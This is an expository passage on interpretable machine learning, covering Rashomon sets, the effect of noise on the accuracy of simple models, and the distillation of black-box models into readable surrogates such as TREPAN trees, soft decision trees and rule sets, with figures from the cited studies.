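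Breiman used the effect against statisticians who read the workings of nature off a simple model, since another model might fit equally well and tell a different story. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, drew a more hopeful conclusion: if there are many good models, some of them may be simple. They define the Rashomon set of a class F as every model whose training loss is within a margin θ of the best:

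Rashomon set = { f in F : loss(f) ≤ lowest loss in F + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. If F is finite, the ratio is the share of its models that are good.

The argument then compares a complex class of models with a simpler class inside it. It requires a measure of the distance between models and makes two assumptions. The first, closeness, is that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ. The second, smoothness, is that nearby models have similar losses, so two models within distance δ of each other differ in loss by at most Kδ for some constant K.

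The Rashomon set is a region in the space of models, and separate balls of radius δ can fit inside it. By the closeness assumption, each ball contains a simple model. These simple models are good because the balls lie inside the Rashomon set, and they are all different because the balls do not overlap. The largest number of balls that fit, called the packing number, is therefore a lower limit on the number of good simple models. A larger Rashomon set has room for more balls, so this limit is higher.

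Whether an accurate simple model exists depends mainly on how close simple models are to good complex ones. If every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ, then so does the best one, and smoothness keeps that simple model's loss within Kδ of the best. So at least one fairly accurate simple model exists, however small the Rashomon set is. A large set adds more of them. It also helps when δ is too big for the Kδ bound to be useful but the loss happens to change slowly.

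For yes-or-no predictions, the distance between two models can be the share of cases on which they disagree. The error rate is then automatically smooth, because two models that disagree on 3% of cases can't differ in error rate by more than 3 percentage points. The remaining question is whether a simple model is close enough to the complex one. Rudin and colleagues consider this reasonable because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones, and because any boosted ensemble is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But that single tree may be far too deep to read. The equivalence shows that trees in general are flexible, but not that a tree of depth five will be close.

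Semenova and colleagues also give a version without closeness, in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1% of the complex models are good, 460 random picks have a probability of 1 − 0.99⁴⁶⁰, or about 99%, of including a good one. They admit that this version is artificial, and their own measurements show that it is far from practice. They estimated the Rashomon ratio for trees of depth seven on 38 classification datasets, with θ set at 5 percentage points. The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷%, or one good tree in 10³⁹. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are at most about 3 × 10¹¹ trees of depth three, so a random sample of that many would almost certainly miss every good one. Where shallow trees succeed, they must therefore be better placed among the complex models than a random sample would be, and counting good models cannot establish that.

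The experiments still found that on the datasets with the largest ratios, five algorithms ranging from logistic regression to boosted trees performed within about 5 points of one another, and their training results carried over to new cases. Semenova and colleagues call such correlations evidence for their theory, not proof. A margin of 5 points is also generous, since all seven models in the FICO comparison would fall within it.

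The packing argument has two further gaps. It concerns training loss, and extending it to new cases requires a simple model that performs well on the whole population, which nobody can check from a sample. Also, "simple" here means belonging to a smaller class in a mathematical sense, so a person may still find the models hard to read.

### How noise shrinks the gap

Suppose that a true rule gives the right answer for every case, but chance flips each recorded outcome with probability η. Even the true rule then has an error rate of η. A simple rule agrees with it except on a share δ of cases. Where they agree, the simple rule is wrong with probability η. Where they disagree, it is wrong with probability 1 − η. Its error rate is therefore

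(1 − δ)η + δ(1 − η) = η + δ(1 − 2η)

and the accuracy lost by using it is δ(1 − 2η). If δ is 3% and η is 20%, the loss is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points, from an error rate of 20% to one of 21.8%. On 1,000 test cases, the rules disagree on about 30. The true rule is right on about 24 of those and the simple rule on about 6. With no noise the loss would be the full 3 points, and with 40% noise it would be 0.6.

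Noise therefore enlarges the Rashomon set by bringing the models' accuracies closer together. With 20% noise, a margin of 5 points includes models that would be up to 8.3 points worse than the best model on clean outcomes. When the target is numerical, random noise adds the same amount to each model's squared error, so the difference between two models stays the same but becomes a smaller part of the total. If a simple model's squared error is 0.05 on clean data and the true function's is 0, noise with a variance of 0.5 raises them to 0.55 and 0.50.

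Whether the smaller loss is real depends on where the noise comes from. If chance events decide who repays a loan, even the true rule cannot predict them, and a lender would lose 1.8 points of accuracy by using the simple rule. If instead a clerk mistyped 20% of the outcomes, the simple rule still misclassifies 3% of actual borrowers, and the errors in the test data make the loss look smaller than it is. The formula also assumes that noise is spread evenly across cases. If the simple rule's errors all fall on cases without noise, it loses the full 3 points, however noisy the other cases are.

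Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, add an argument about how people train models. It has four steps:

1. Noise makes a model's loss vary more from case to case. For a model with error rate e, the variance is e(1 − e). A model that errs on 5% of clean cases errs on 23% after 20% of outcomes are flipped, and the variance rises from 0.048 to 0.177.
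2. Higher variance allows a larger gap between training and test error. The main term in their bound grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it nearly doubles.
3. The modeller notices the gap on held-back data and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees. When the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that did best on held-back data fell.
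4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models is good, so an even simpler good model may exist.

Both measurements and a proof support the last step. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as the researchers allowed deeper trees or linear models with more terms. They also proved that it falls with depth for fully grown trees, but the proof requires every leaf of every good tree to get at least θn more cases right than wrong, where n is the number of training cases, a condition they regard as typical. But a fully grown tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, so if θ is 1%, the cases it gets right would have to outnumber those it gets wrong by 128% of all training cases, which is impossible. At that value of θ, the proof covers only shallower trees.

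Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. In one experiment, they added up to 25% noise to 12 datasets, and the number of good trees of depth four rose on average. The path also depends on the amount of data. The modeller in step 3 chooses a simpler class because the sample is too small to support a complex one, even if a complex process produced the outcomes. With ten times as many cases, the modeller might not need the simpler class, and the complex model could predict more accurately.

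In a 2025 essay on Breiman, Rudin generalises this theory, claiming that the Rashomon effect removes the conflict between accuracy and simplicity. Rudin restricts the claim to problems with enough noise and a class of simple models that approximates the complex class well. Complex networks easily outperform simple models in vision and language, where there is little noise. For example, a picture of a chair always shows a chair. But low noise does not always favour complexity. Rudin and colleagues note that almost any method can recognise the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection because the digits are so distinct.

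The essay also recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman in 2001 that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on the same data. Breiman regarded this as an exception, but Rudin calls it the norm and writes that complex networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. That was a fair description of much tabular work for two decades, but it is now too strong. The foundation models at the top of TabArena consistently outperform EBMs, though often by a small margin, as the noise argument would predict.

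### Copying a fixed function

The noise argument applies when a model learns from outcomes, but not when it learns to imitate another model. A black box always gives the same answer for the same input, so the noise rate η is zero, and a simple rule that disagrees with it on 3% of cases loses 3 points of fidelity, however noisy the original data were. Rudin and colleagues conclude that explaining an already chosen model will generally involve a trade-off, while learning from real, noisy labels will not. The second claim is too strong, because the accuracy loss, δ(1 − 2η), is above zero whenever the simple rule differs from the true one and η is below one half. A safer claim is that learning from noisy outcomes may involve no noticeable trade-off.

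The target also matters because a model trained on outcomes can be any member of the Rashomon set, while a copy has to match one particular member, including its mistakes. Suppose that, with 20% noise, a black box disagrees with the true rule on 5% of cases and a simple rule disagrees with it on a different 3%. The simple rule predicts outcomes more accurately, with an error rate of 21.8% against 23%. But if it is meant to copy the black box, it is wrong on 8% of cases.

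Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a fixed function has drawbacks, including a loss of fairness. They imagine a college that ranks applicants by a known function of their features. The function ignores which of two groups an applicant is in, but fewer members of the disadvantaged group have the features that lead to high values. Simplifying the function means ignoring some features, pooling the applicants who now look alike, and giving each of them the pool's average value.

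Suppose that in their main example each group has 500 applicants, and an applicant needs both strong grades and a strong essay to be qualified. In the advantaged group, 90% have strong grades and 80% have strong essays, independently of each other. In the disadvantaged group, the figures are 10% and 20%. If the college ignores essays, its top lump consists of the 450 advantaged and 50 disadvantaged applicants with strong grades, of whom 360 and 10 are qualified. If the college had only ten places and used essays, it could give them all to qualified disadvantaged applicants, whereas ten random picks from the lump would include about seven qualified applicants and one disadvantaged one.

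Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that such an improvement is always possible. For every simple rule, another rule does at least as well on both average quality and the share of disadvantaged applicants, however many applicants the college admits, and strictly better on both for some number. Simplifying also creates a reason to discriminate. Among applicants with strong grades, 80% of the advantaged group are qualified but only 20% of the disadvantaged group. A college that cannot see the essays could therefore improve its predictions by marking down disadvantaged applicants, which would not help if it could see the essays.

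The theorem does not imply that the most accurate rule is the fairest. If the college admits 370 people using the full function, only 10, or 2.7%, come from the disadvantaged group, compared with 10% if it ignores essays. The better rule in the theorem may also have to use group membership, which the law can forbid.

The result does not contradict the Rashomon argument, because it excludes the conditions under which a simple model can match a complex one. It assumes that the college knows the exact value for every combination of features, and that no two combinations have the same value. A real modeller has to estimate these values from past cases. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, so most would have few cases or none, and even a complex model must group some together. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept that modellers simplify for this reason, but point out that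 simplifying may still reduce fairness.

### Where simple models must fail

Noise reduces how much accuracy a simple model loses each time it disagrees with the true rule, but this doesn't help much if every simple model disagrees with the rule on a large share of cases. The standard example is exclusive-or. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. Each feature is uninformative by itself, like the hour in the bike-hire example, so the additive model with the lowest squared error has two flat curves and predicts ½ for every case, with an R² of 0.

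If the model must answer yes or no, this constant is wrong about half the time, so δ is 50%. With 20% noise, the loss is 50 × 0.6 = 30 points. Rudin and colleagues suggest that modellers can use the type of data and the level of noise to judge whether simple models are likely to be accurate enough. But the exclusive-or has the same noise as the earlier example and its loss is nearly 17 times as large, so the noise level cannot be used to estimate δ.

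A single pair term, or a tree with four leaves, solves the exclusive-or completely, but neither is enough for its extension to more features, called parity. The parity of k features is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Changing any one feature reverses the answer, so a leaf that leaves even one feature untested covers equal numbers of cases with each answer. An exact tree must therefore test all k features on every path, which takes 2ᵏ leaves: 8 for three features, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. A GAM with pair terms can't predict parity even for three features, because no pair carries any information about the outcome.

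Yet parity is easy to understand when stated as "the answer is 1 if an odd number of features are 1". A model that can count and check for oddness can express this rule simply, while a tree has to be very complicated to express it. When trees and GAMs fail, a different kind of readable model may therefore still work.

Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, ask in general when small trees can reproduce a fixed yes-or-no rule. The modeller chooses a set of simple tests, such as "is this point to the left of this line?", and builds trees from them. The measure of complexity is the tree's depth. For any set of tests with a finite VC dimension, they prove that exactly one of three things is true:

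- For some distribution of the data, no tree gets arbitrarily close to the rule.
- Trees can get arbitrarily close for every distribution, but no formula that turns the desired accuracy into a depth works for all of them.
- One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every level of accuracy.

In their example, the rule is whether a point lies inside a disk. If the tests use only a point's horizontal position, no tree can separate an inside point from an outside point directly above it. If the tests can use lines at any angle, trees can approximate the disk as closely as desired, but they need more and more lines as the data concentrate near its edge. If a ring around the disk contains no data, a polygon with its sides in the ring can enclose the disk, and a tree of fixed depth can test those sides one after another. For a disk of radius 1, eight sides are enough if the ring is 0.1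 wide, and 23 if it is 0.01 wide.

Surprisingly, Bressan and colleagues show that if a rule can be approximated by trees whose depth grows slowly as the demand for accuracy rises, then a fixed depth is enough. Their proof resembles boosting. If trees of some fixed depth can always do slightly better than guessing, then a majority vote of a limited number of them is right on every case in a suitable sample, and one can merge these trees into a single deeper tree.

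However, the fixed depth can be enormous. With k yes-or-no features as the tests, a tree of depth k can reproduce any rule, so every rule falls into the third group, even the parity of twenty features, which needs about a million leaves. The theorem also requires the tree to work for every possible distribution, while a modeller faces only one, and it doesn't address how much data and computing time finding the tree would take. It is most useful as a warning that small trees have trouble when many cases lie close to a curved boundary. They do better when there is a clear gap.

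### Can a modeller tell in advance?

Nobody can observe δ directly, so the practical advice relies on indirect signs. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several different kinds of standard algorithms. If they all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large, and it is worth using computing time to search for an interpretable model. Rudin and colleagues advise using black boxes to set a baseline, then trying to match it with recent interpretable methods.

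This test can mislead, for example when the outcome is a noiseless parity of twenty features. An algorithm designed to look for parities could find the exact rule from a few dozen cases, but logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees would all be right only about half the time, even with a few thousand. Their equal scores could be mistaken for a sign that the outcomes are very noisy and that a simple model is therefore as good as any. Equal scores don't rule out a pattern that all the methods tried so far have missed.

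## Can an interpretable surrogate replace a trained black box?

Someone who has trained a black box can fit a small tree or rule set to its outputs, discard the black box, and use the small model for all later predictions. The small model usually doesn't reproduce the black box's outputs exactly, but for this purpose fidelity to the black box matters less than accuracy on real outcomes. Fitting the small model to the black box is worthwhile if it predicts those outcomes better than the same kind of model trained on them directly.

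### The procedure

1. Train the black box on past cases, and hold back test cases that neither model will see.
2. Choose the inputs for the queries. They can be the training cases, other real cases with no recorded outcome, or artificial cases.
3. Run the black box on these inputs and record its outputs, either as scores or as yes-or-no verdicts.
4. Fit the interpretable model to these outputs instead of the real outcomes.
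5. On the test cases, compare the surrogate with the black box to get its fidelity, and with the real outcomes to get its accuracy. For a baseline, train the same kind of model on the outcomes.

Neither of the two measurements determines the other. If two yes-or-no classifiers are each right on 90% of cases but make different mistakes, they can disagree on as many as 20%. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) therefore sets four tests for a readable rule that is meant to stand in for such a model. The rule's scores must correlate with the model's at 0.85 or higher. Its accuracy must be within 3 percentage points of the model's, on average over 49 datasets. The two must also agree case by case, with a κ of at least 0.8, where

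κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If the surrogate and the black box each predict "no" for 90% of cases, they would agree on 82% by chance, so an actual agreement of 90% gives a κ of only 0.44. The fourth test is to intervene on the network itself, to exclude rules that match it only when it is left undisturbed.

### Why a copy can beat a model trained on outcomes

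Suppose one leaf of a small tree holds 20 past borrowers, and such borrowers default 30% of the time. Each record shows only whether the borrower defaulted, so the share of defaults among the 20 will typically differ from 30% by about 10 points. The black box has also learned from similar borrowers elsewhere in the data, and its scores for these 20 might average 33%. A tree fitted to those scores is then off by 3 points in this leaf, while a tree fitted to the outcomes is off by about 10. Noise in the outcomes can also cause poor splits.

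With 2,000 borrowers in the leaf, an estimate based on their outcomes would be off by only about 1 point, and the tree fitted to the scores would be less accurate than the one fitted to the outcomes. Copying the black box should therefore help most when data are scarce and noisy.

The example uses scores (soft outputs). Verdicts (hard outputs) carry less information, because scores of 0.51 and 0.97 both become a "yes".

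A black box can also label as many extra cases as the modeller wants. Trees benefit from this more than most models, because each split divides the data and leaves few cases for the lower splits. But the black box may behave oddly on artificial cases that look nothing like its training data.

However good the black box is, the surrogate comes from the same class as a model trained directly, so neither can be more accurate than the best model in that class. Copying the black box may find a better small tree than direct training does, but it can also produce a worse model. In the insurance example from Eshbaugh, the linear surrogate predicted real outcomes less accurately than a linear regression fitted to them. A linear model has few weights to estimate, so the network probably had little noise to remove, and the surrogate took on the network's errors.

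### From TREPAN to soft trees

Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a neural network. TREPAN uses at least 1,000 cases to choose each split. When too few training cases reach that point in the tree, it generates more by drawing each feature's value from its distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions higher up the branch, and uses the network to classify them.

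TREPAN next expands the leaf with the highest value of

share of cases that reach the leaf × (1 − fidelity in the leaf)

A leaf with 40% of the cases and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.04, so it comes before a leaf with 10% of the cases and a fidelity of 70%, which scores 0.03. The splits can take an "m of n" form, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 splits and compared them with trees trained on outcomes, both ordinary ones from the standard C4.5 algorithm and ones that use the same "m of n" splits as TREPAN.

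| Data | Cases | Accuracy of network | C4.5 tree | "m of n" tree | TREPAN tree | Fidelity of TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 303 | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Votes in Congress | 435 | 92.2% | 89.2% | 87.8% | 90.8% | 95.9% |
| DNA promoters | 468 | 90.6% | 84.4% | 83.5% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1% | 90.3% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 92.4% |

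The TREPAN trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly trained tree on all four datasets, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. The "m of n" trees are the fairer comparison because they use the same kind of split as TREPAN. TREPAN closed 73% of the accuracy gap between the "m of n" trees and the network on heart disease, 68% on votes, 58% on promoters and 16% on protein-coding DNA. This benefit shrank as the number of cases rose, as the borrower example would suggest, but four datasets are too few to establish a trend. On the largest dataset, TREPAN's main advantage was a smaller tree, with 10 splits compared with 155 for C4.5.

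On the promoter data, the TREPAN tree predicted the true class for 87.6% of examples and agreed with the network on 85.7%, so the tree was right in some of the cases where the two disagreed.

Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, made more use of soft outputs. Each inner node of their tree multiplies every input by a learned weight, adds a constant, and converts the sum into a probability of going right:

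p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Each leaf of a soft decision tree holds a fixed set of class probabilities, and the tree predicts with the leaf that the case is most likely to reach. Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained a tree of depth eight to classify MNIST digits, using a blend of the true labels and a network's probabilities. Its accuracy was 96.76%, against 94.45% for a tree trained on the labels alone and 99.21% for the network, so the blend closed about half the gap. On a table of measurements of printed letters, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 81.0%, which closed only a sixth of the gap to the 95.9% reached by the networks that supplied the probabilities. Small soft trees probably cannot express much of what those networks had learned.

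These trees are also harder to read than TREPAN's. Each node weighs all the inputs at once, so explaining one digit means inspecting eight sets of 784 pixel weights. This is tolerable for images because people can view the weights as a picture. In a tree that predicts the winner of Connect Four from the board, Frosst and Hinton could see that the first node separates games played at the edges from games played in the centre. For a table of unrelated columns, there is no such picture, and each path through the tree is a chain of linear models with a weight for every column.

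### Exact copies

Some black boxes can be copied exactly by a single decision tree. A random forest compares features with fixed thresholds, which divide the possible inputs into regions where the forest gives the same answer. Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, gave an algorithm that finds the smallest single tree that matches the forest in every region. It finds the best trees for small regions and combines them into trees for larger regions. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in all cases. Even checking that a given tree matches the forest is NP-hard.

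The experiments used forests of ten trees with at most eight leaves each. These are the average numbers of leaves for four of the six datasets, when the algorithm makes the tree as shallow as possible:

| Data | Leaves in forest | Leaves in exact copy | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy of forest | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61 | 2,279 | 36 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
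| Diabetes | 54 | 460 | 79 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| FICO loans | 47 | 71 | 16 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| HTRU2 (pulsar signals) | 43 | 20 | 13 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Average of all six | 51 | 567 | 33 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

Minimising the number of leaves instead of the depth reduces the average number of leaves from 567 to 227, which is still far too many to read. Most of the extra leaves are needed only to match the forest on combinations of features that no training case has, some of which are impossible, such as a pregnant man. The pruning step removes every split that has training cases on only one side, so the pruned tree still gives the forest's answer for every training case, with about a seventeenth of the leaves.

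An exact copy also has the same accuracy as the original. On the FICO loans that accuracy was 69.7%, whereas Rudin and colleagues got about 72% from a seven-leaf tree trained directly on the loan outcomes. The two teams prepared and divided the data differently, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a copy is of little use when the original is mediocre. The method has also been tested only on small forests. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of features, although Vidal and colleagues offer a faster version that is still exact but produces trees about 20% larger.

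### A foundation model that chooses the interactions

Tabular foundation models are now the most accurate predictors on many tables, so they should be good models to distill from. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to choose which interactions an EBM should include. The EBM then learns its curves and interaction terms from the real outcomes rather than the foundation model's predictions, so it is not strictly a surrogate.

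The TabDistill method starts by giving the training data to the foundation model TabPFN. For each case, the tool SPEX hides various subsets of the features and records how the prediction changes. From these changes it estimates which groups of two or three features have a joint effect. TabDistill counts how often each group turns up across the cases and passes the most frequent ones to the EBM. FAST, the usual screening test for EBMs, covers only pairs.

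Jia and colleagues ranked nine ways of choosing interactions, with 1 as the best rank, on 35 regression and 44 classification datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. On regression, measured by mean absolute error, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.82 and FAST had 3.56 when the EBM could have only one interaction. With eight interactions, the ranks were 4.23 and 4.91. The choice matters less when the model has room for most of the useful candidates. On classification, measured by AUC, FAST was slightly ahead with five or six interactions.

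These ranks overstate the difference because seven of the nine methods are versions of TabDistill that differ only in how they score interactions. If the foundation model finds a better pair of features than FAST does, all seven versions may find it, and that one pair would then lower FAST by seven places.

A second comparison ranked six models on the regression datasets from one collection. The EBM used four interactions chosen by TabDistill.

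| Model | Average rank, absolute error | Average rank, squared error |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| EBM with TabDistill | 2.26 | 2.37 |
| XGBoost | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 | 4.19 |
| Spline GAM with TabDistill | 4.65 | 4.69 |
| Decision tree | 4.78 | 4.78 |

The EBM beat XGBoost's boosted trees and came closest to the foundation model, TabPFN. It is unclear how much of this is due to TabDistill, because the comparison did not include an EBM with interactions selected by FAST. Small tables also suit restricted models. On TabArena, which includes much larger tables, boosted trees are well ahead of EBMs on regression. Ranks also do not show how large the remaining gap to TabPFN is.

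In one of the datasets, which lists 1,538 used Fiat 500s, TabDistill found a joint effect of longitude, latitude and model type on price. Prices vary by location differently for sport models than for the rest. FAST cannot find such three-way interactions. To see the effect, a reader needs a separate map for each type of car, so the gain in accuracy comes with a term that is harder to read. Jia and colleagues also warn that the foundation model may pass on spurious interactions and that the search is often slow on large datasets.

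### Real inputs against random ones

*NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) tests a method for evolving rule sets when the original data are no longer available, perhaps for privacy reasons. The method starts with 100 candidates and, for 200 generations, keeps those that agree most often with a neural network's predictions, then recombines and alters them. The baseline evolves rules in the same way, but to match the recorded outcomes.

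The three datasets are medical. Kodavanti and colleagues trained the networks only on the middle 80%, 90% or 95% of the distribution, then tested every model on unseen middle cases and on the extreme ones. The network labelled the real training inputs in one version and the same number of random inputs in another, with each feature drawn from anywhere in its range. The table averages the accuracies over the three splits.

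| Data | Test cases | Network | Rules from outcomes | Rules from network, real inputs | Rules from network, random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Middle | 96.8% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 87.8% |
| Breast cancer | Extreme | 87.8% | 90.9% | 92.7% | 88.7% |
| Heart disease | Middle | 89.0% | 88.6% | 88.7% | 83.9% |
| Heart disease | Extreme | 74.7% | 83.0% | 84.3% | 82.1% |
| Diabetes | Middle | 73.4% | 71.7% | 71.8% | 70.2% |
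| Diabetes | Extreme | 70.2% | 69.1% | 70.5% | 69.9% |

With real inputs, rules learned by copying the network were slightly better than rules learned from the outcomes, by an average of 0.6 points on middle cases and 1.5 points on extreme ones. On the extreme cases, the copied rules also did better than the network on average, so some of what the network had learned from the middle of the data did not apply to the extremes, and the rules left it out.

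Rules trained on random inputs scored 3.8 points lower on middle cases and 2.3 points lower on extreme ones than rules trained on real inputs. On middle cases, they also did worse than rules learned from outcomes in all nine comparisons. Many random inputs combine values that no patient has, and the network's training doesn't control its output for those combinations. A small rule set that has to match the network there too has fewer rules left to fit real patients. TREPAN's artificial cases were less of a problem because it drew values in their usual proportions and added the cases to real ones instead of replacing them. Still, someone who has a network but no data cannot train rules on outcomes, and may find a loss of a few points acceptable.

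Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the benefit of copying to the network smoothing out noise in the labels. Another of their experiments suggests that a preference for short rule sets can achieve the same effect more easily. When they bred rules again with this preference, the average size fell from between 39 and 197 conditions to between 1.5 and 14. The preference kept the rules from fitting noise, and copying the network no longer improved accuracy. Rules copied from the network and rules learned from outcomes both averaged 84.7% on middle cases, and on extreme cases they averaged 82.6% and 82.8%, respectively.

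### Predictors read off an explanation

People also form a simple model of a black box when they look at plots that explain it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measured how good that model is. A partial dependence plot, for example, shows the black box's average prediction when one feature is set to a given value in every case and the other features are left unchanged. To predict a new case, a reader can find how far each feature's curve is above or below its own average at that case's value, then add these differences to the overall average prediction. This gives an additive model without any fitting.

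Selbæk and Hammer did the same with three other methods. SHAP divides each prediction among the features, LIME fits a linear model around each case, and accumulated local effects add up the small changes in the prediction as a feature increases. They used four kinds of black box, trained on 13 real datasets. The AUCs are averages over the datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Predictor | Fidelity (R²) | AUC on real outcomes |
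|---|---|---|
| Black box | | 0.917 |
| GAM fitted to outcomes | | 0.900 |
| Built from SHAP | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| Built from partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.890 |
| Linear model fitted to outcomes | | 0.883 |
| Built from accumulated local effects | 0.71 | 0.870 |
| Built from LIME | 0.54 | 0.845 |

Shuffling the values along each curve reduced the SHAP predictor's fidelity from 0.80 to −0.42, so its score depends on the shapes of the curves.

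The GAM fitted to the outcomes predicted better than every predictor built from an explanation, so a modeller who wanted an additive model would have gained nothing by first training a black box and adding up its plots. A theorem in the paper helps explain this. If the features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation to the black box, and it misses only the interactions, which a GAM without pair terms also misses. Real features are seldom independent, which is probably why SHAP did better than partial dependence here.

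These predictors take their curves from explanations instead of learning them, so the result does not show that surrogates are useless. Testing the borrower argument would require a GAM trained on the black box's outputs, and the comparison on outcomes does not include one.

### When a surrogate narrows the gap

Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou ran the broadest test as part of their study of 90 datasets. For each dataset, they replaced the training labels with the best black box's predictions and trained small models on the relabeled data. They limited all the interpretable models in the study to seven elements, such as leaves, rules or coefficients.

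On average, the surrogates were slightly more accurate than readable models trained on the outcomes. The whole benefit came from datasets where a black box was more accurate than the readable models. Where a readable model was already as good as the black box or better, surrogates made no significant difference. This makes sense, since there is little to learn from a black box that predicts no better. Goethals and colleagues therefore advise starting with a readable model and trying surrogates only if a black box is better by a margin that matters.

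The benefit may be smaller than it looks. The researchers used test scores to pick the best surrogate from five types and the best directly trained model from only three, so the surrogates had more chances to score well by luck. They also used test scores to identify the datasets on which the black box beat the readable model. On some of those datasets, the readable model will merely have been unlucky on the test cases, and almost any other model would look like an improvement.

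### Does a good surrogate make the black box redundant?

Rudin objects that a perfect surrogate makes the black box unnecessary, while an imperfect one misrepresents it. Keeping both also means troubleshooting two models instead of one. Vidal and colleagues made exact single-tree copies of forests, which fit the first part of the objection because a forest has no further use once its tree exists.

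The objection is strong when the black box still makes the predictions and the surrogate is offered as its explanation, but much weaker when the surrogate makes the predictions itself. Frosst and Hinton intend the soft tree to be used in place of the network, so the tree shows exactly how each prediction was made. Even if it disagreed with the discarded network on 14% of cases, as TREPAN's tree did on the promoters, its explanations would still be accurate because they describe its own predictions.

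Most of the evidence that small models benefit from copying a black box comes from comparisons with fairly weak ways of training them directly on outcomes. C4.5 chooses one split at a time, and the rule sets that gained from copying had no penalty on their size. A better algorithm for learning from outcomes might find an equally good small model without anyone having to train a black box first.

But a better algorithm has to search an enormous number of trees. A black box can narrow this search while the small tree still learns from the real outcomes. McTavish, Zhong and colleagues (2021) do this with boosted trees in *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles*. They consider only thresholds that were useful in the boosted trees, limit the depth of the small tree, and stop searching for further splits in a part of the data once the small tree does as well there as the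 boosted trees. These shortcuts cut the running time by several orders of magnitude, and in many cases the small trees were as accurate as the black box.

With λ as the penalty per leaf, they prove for the first shortcut that on the training data

error of small tree − error of boosted trees ≤ λ × (leaves in exact copy − leaves in small tree)

where the exact copy is any single tree that gives the same answers on the training data as the boosted trees restricted to those thresholds. If such a copy has 33 leaves, the small tree has 7 and λ is 0.001, the small tree can be at most 2.6 percentage points worse. If λ is 0.01, the limit is 26 points, which guarantees very little.

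Rudin, a co-author of that work, had already accepted in 2018 that black boxes are useful for finding out how accurate a model can be. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether to train a black box than about which model should make the decisions.

There is also a theoretical reason to think that a trained network can make the search easier. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree faster than any known algorithm can learn the tree from data or queries. It assumes that the network represents the tree's intermediate steps in a simple, linear form. When this holds, training has already done the hard part of the search. The algorithm needs access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on a secret model that only answers queries.

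An interpretable model can also replace only part of a black box. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes hybrid models, in which a rule set handles the cases it covers and a black box handles the rest. The training algorithm jointly chooses the rules and the region they cover, balancing accuracy, the rules' complexity, and the share of cases they decide. If rules did as well as the black box on 80% of loan applications, a lender could use them for those. The other 20% of applicants, who probably include the hardest cases, would still get decisions that nobody can follow.

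## What do the leftover errors of an interpretable model contain, and can they be repaired?

When a surrogate replaces a black box, its errors on real outcomes come partly from the black box and partly from imperfect copying. With y for the outcome, f for the black box's prediction and g for the surrogate's, the error y − g is the sum of y − f and f − g. Squaring this sum and averaging over cases gives

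E(y − g)² = E(y − f)² + E(f − g)² + 2E[(y − f)(f − g)]

where E means the average. The first term on the right is the black box's own squared error, and E(f − g)² is the disagreement that fidelity measures. The last term is zero if the black box predicts the true average outcome for every combination of features, because its errors then average zero both where the surrogate is too high and where it is too low. It is negative if the surrogate smooths away some of the black box's mistakes. This must have happened among the richest tenth in Eshbaugh's housing data, where the surrogate was more accurate than the network.

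Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1, of which 0.30 is noise, and the black box explains the other 0.70. A surrogate with a fidelity of 0.95 misses 5% of the variance in the black box's outputs, or 0.035. The last term is zero here, so the surrogate's squared error is 0.30 + 0.035 = 0.335. Its R² against real outcomes is 0.665, compared with 0.70 for the black box.

This small average loss can be concentrated in a few cases. If the surrogate copies the black box perfectly on 95% of cases, all the disagreement falls on the other 5%, where it averages 0.035 / 0.05 = 0.70. The surrogate's mean squared error on those cases is then 1.00. If their outcomes have the same mean and variance as everyone else's, the surrogate predicts them no better than guessing the overall average.

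### Where the errors gather

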